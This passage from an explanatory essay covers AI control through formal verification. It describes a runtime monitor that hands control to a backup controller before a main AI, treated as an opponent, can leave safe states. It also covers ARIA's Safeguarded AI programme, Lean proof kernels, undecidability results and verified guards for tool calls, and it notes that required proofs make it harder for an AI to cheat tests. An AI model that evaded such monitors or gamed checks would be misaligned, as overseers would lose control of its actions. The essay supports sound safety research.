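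Ammann also describes a design that needs only short-term checks of the main AI. A monitor hands control to a simple backup controller before the main AI can take the system out of the states from which the backup can keep it safe. In ATL terms, these are the states where ⟨⟨*backup*⟩⟩□*safe* is true. The coalition has one member, so an algorithm can find these states in a finite model, and the main AI can count as an opponent.

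Runtime monitoring can be useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong. It may detect the error too late, though, if the first sign is that the backups are gone. Hatfield-Dodds also likes runtime monitoring, but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

The British programme has become less ambitious about controlling AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million, according to its page *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. In the programme thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely and turns first to cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change mainly to the speed of AI progress, so the change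 doesn't show that the critics were right about world models. Still, the new focus is on software, which is easier to model faithfully than people or cells.

### What AI-written proofs change

Proof assistants such as Lean contain a *kernel*, a small program that checks every step of a proof. An AI can search for the proof, but people need to trust only the kernel and the statement it has checked. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that requiring a proof makes it harder for an AI to cheat, because a proof must cover all cases, not only those in a test.

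AI systems have quickly improved at formal mathematics. Ammann reported in early 2025 that the best success rate on the miniF2F benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI for the programme because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

A proof can confirm in a single case that a coalition can stay safe forever, which a level-by-level search cannot do. The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* mentions about 40 five-state Turing machines that researchers believed, but could not prove, would never halt. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines with a machine-checked proof. The result for each machine also settles whether agents 1 and 2 can stay safe in the game built from it.

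No AI can determine for every game whether the two agents can stay safe. Suppose that whenever they can, this is provable from some fixed set of sound axioms. An algorithm could then run the level-by-level search alongside a search through all possible proofs. The first would end if the agents can't stay safe, and the second would end if they can, so together they would decide an undecidable problem. Therefore, for any such axioms, there is a game in which the agents can stay safe but no proof of it exists. A better AI finds existing proofs faster, and stronger axioms settle more games, but some games always remain unsettled.

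It's unclear how often real fleets produce such cases. CSER writes that it takes deliberate effort to create a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This claim fits ordinary software, which people write with some idea of why it should work, but it is weaker evidence about fleets of AI agents, whose developers may not know what strategies the agents could find.

The clearest gain is in verifying the software that restricts the agents, such as the program that approves tool calls. HACMS, a US defence research programme, showed that this kind of verification can work. According to Ammann's thesis, its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take too much labour for large systems, but AI could greatly reduce that labour.

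But a kernel can't check whether the model is right. It would accept a proof that the guard can stop both file experts and database experts, even if a real file expert could also use "drop". Ammann therefore expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.
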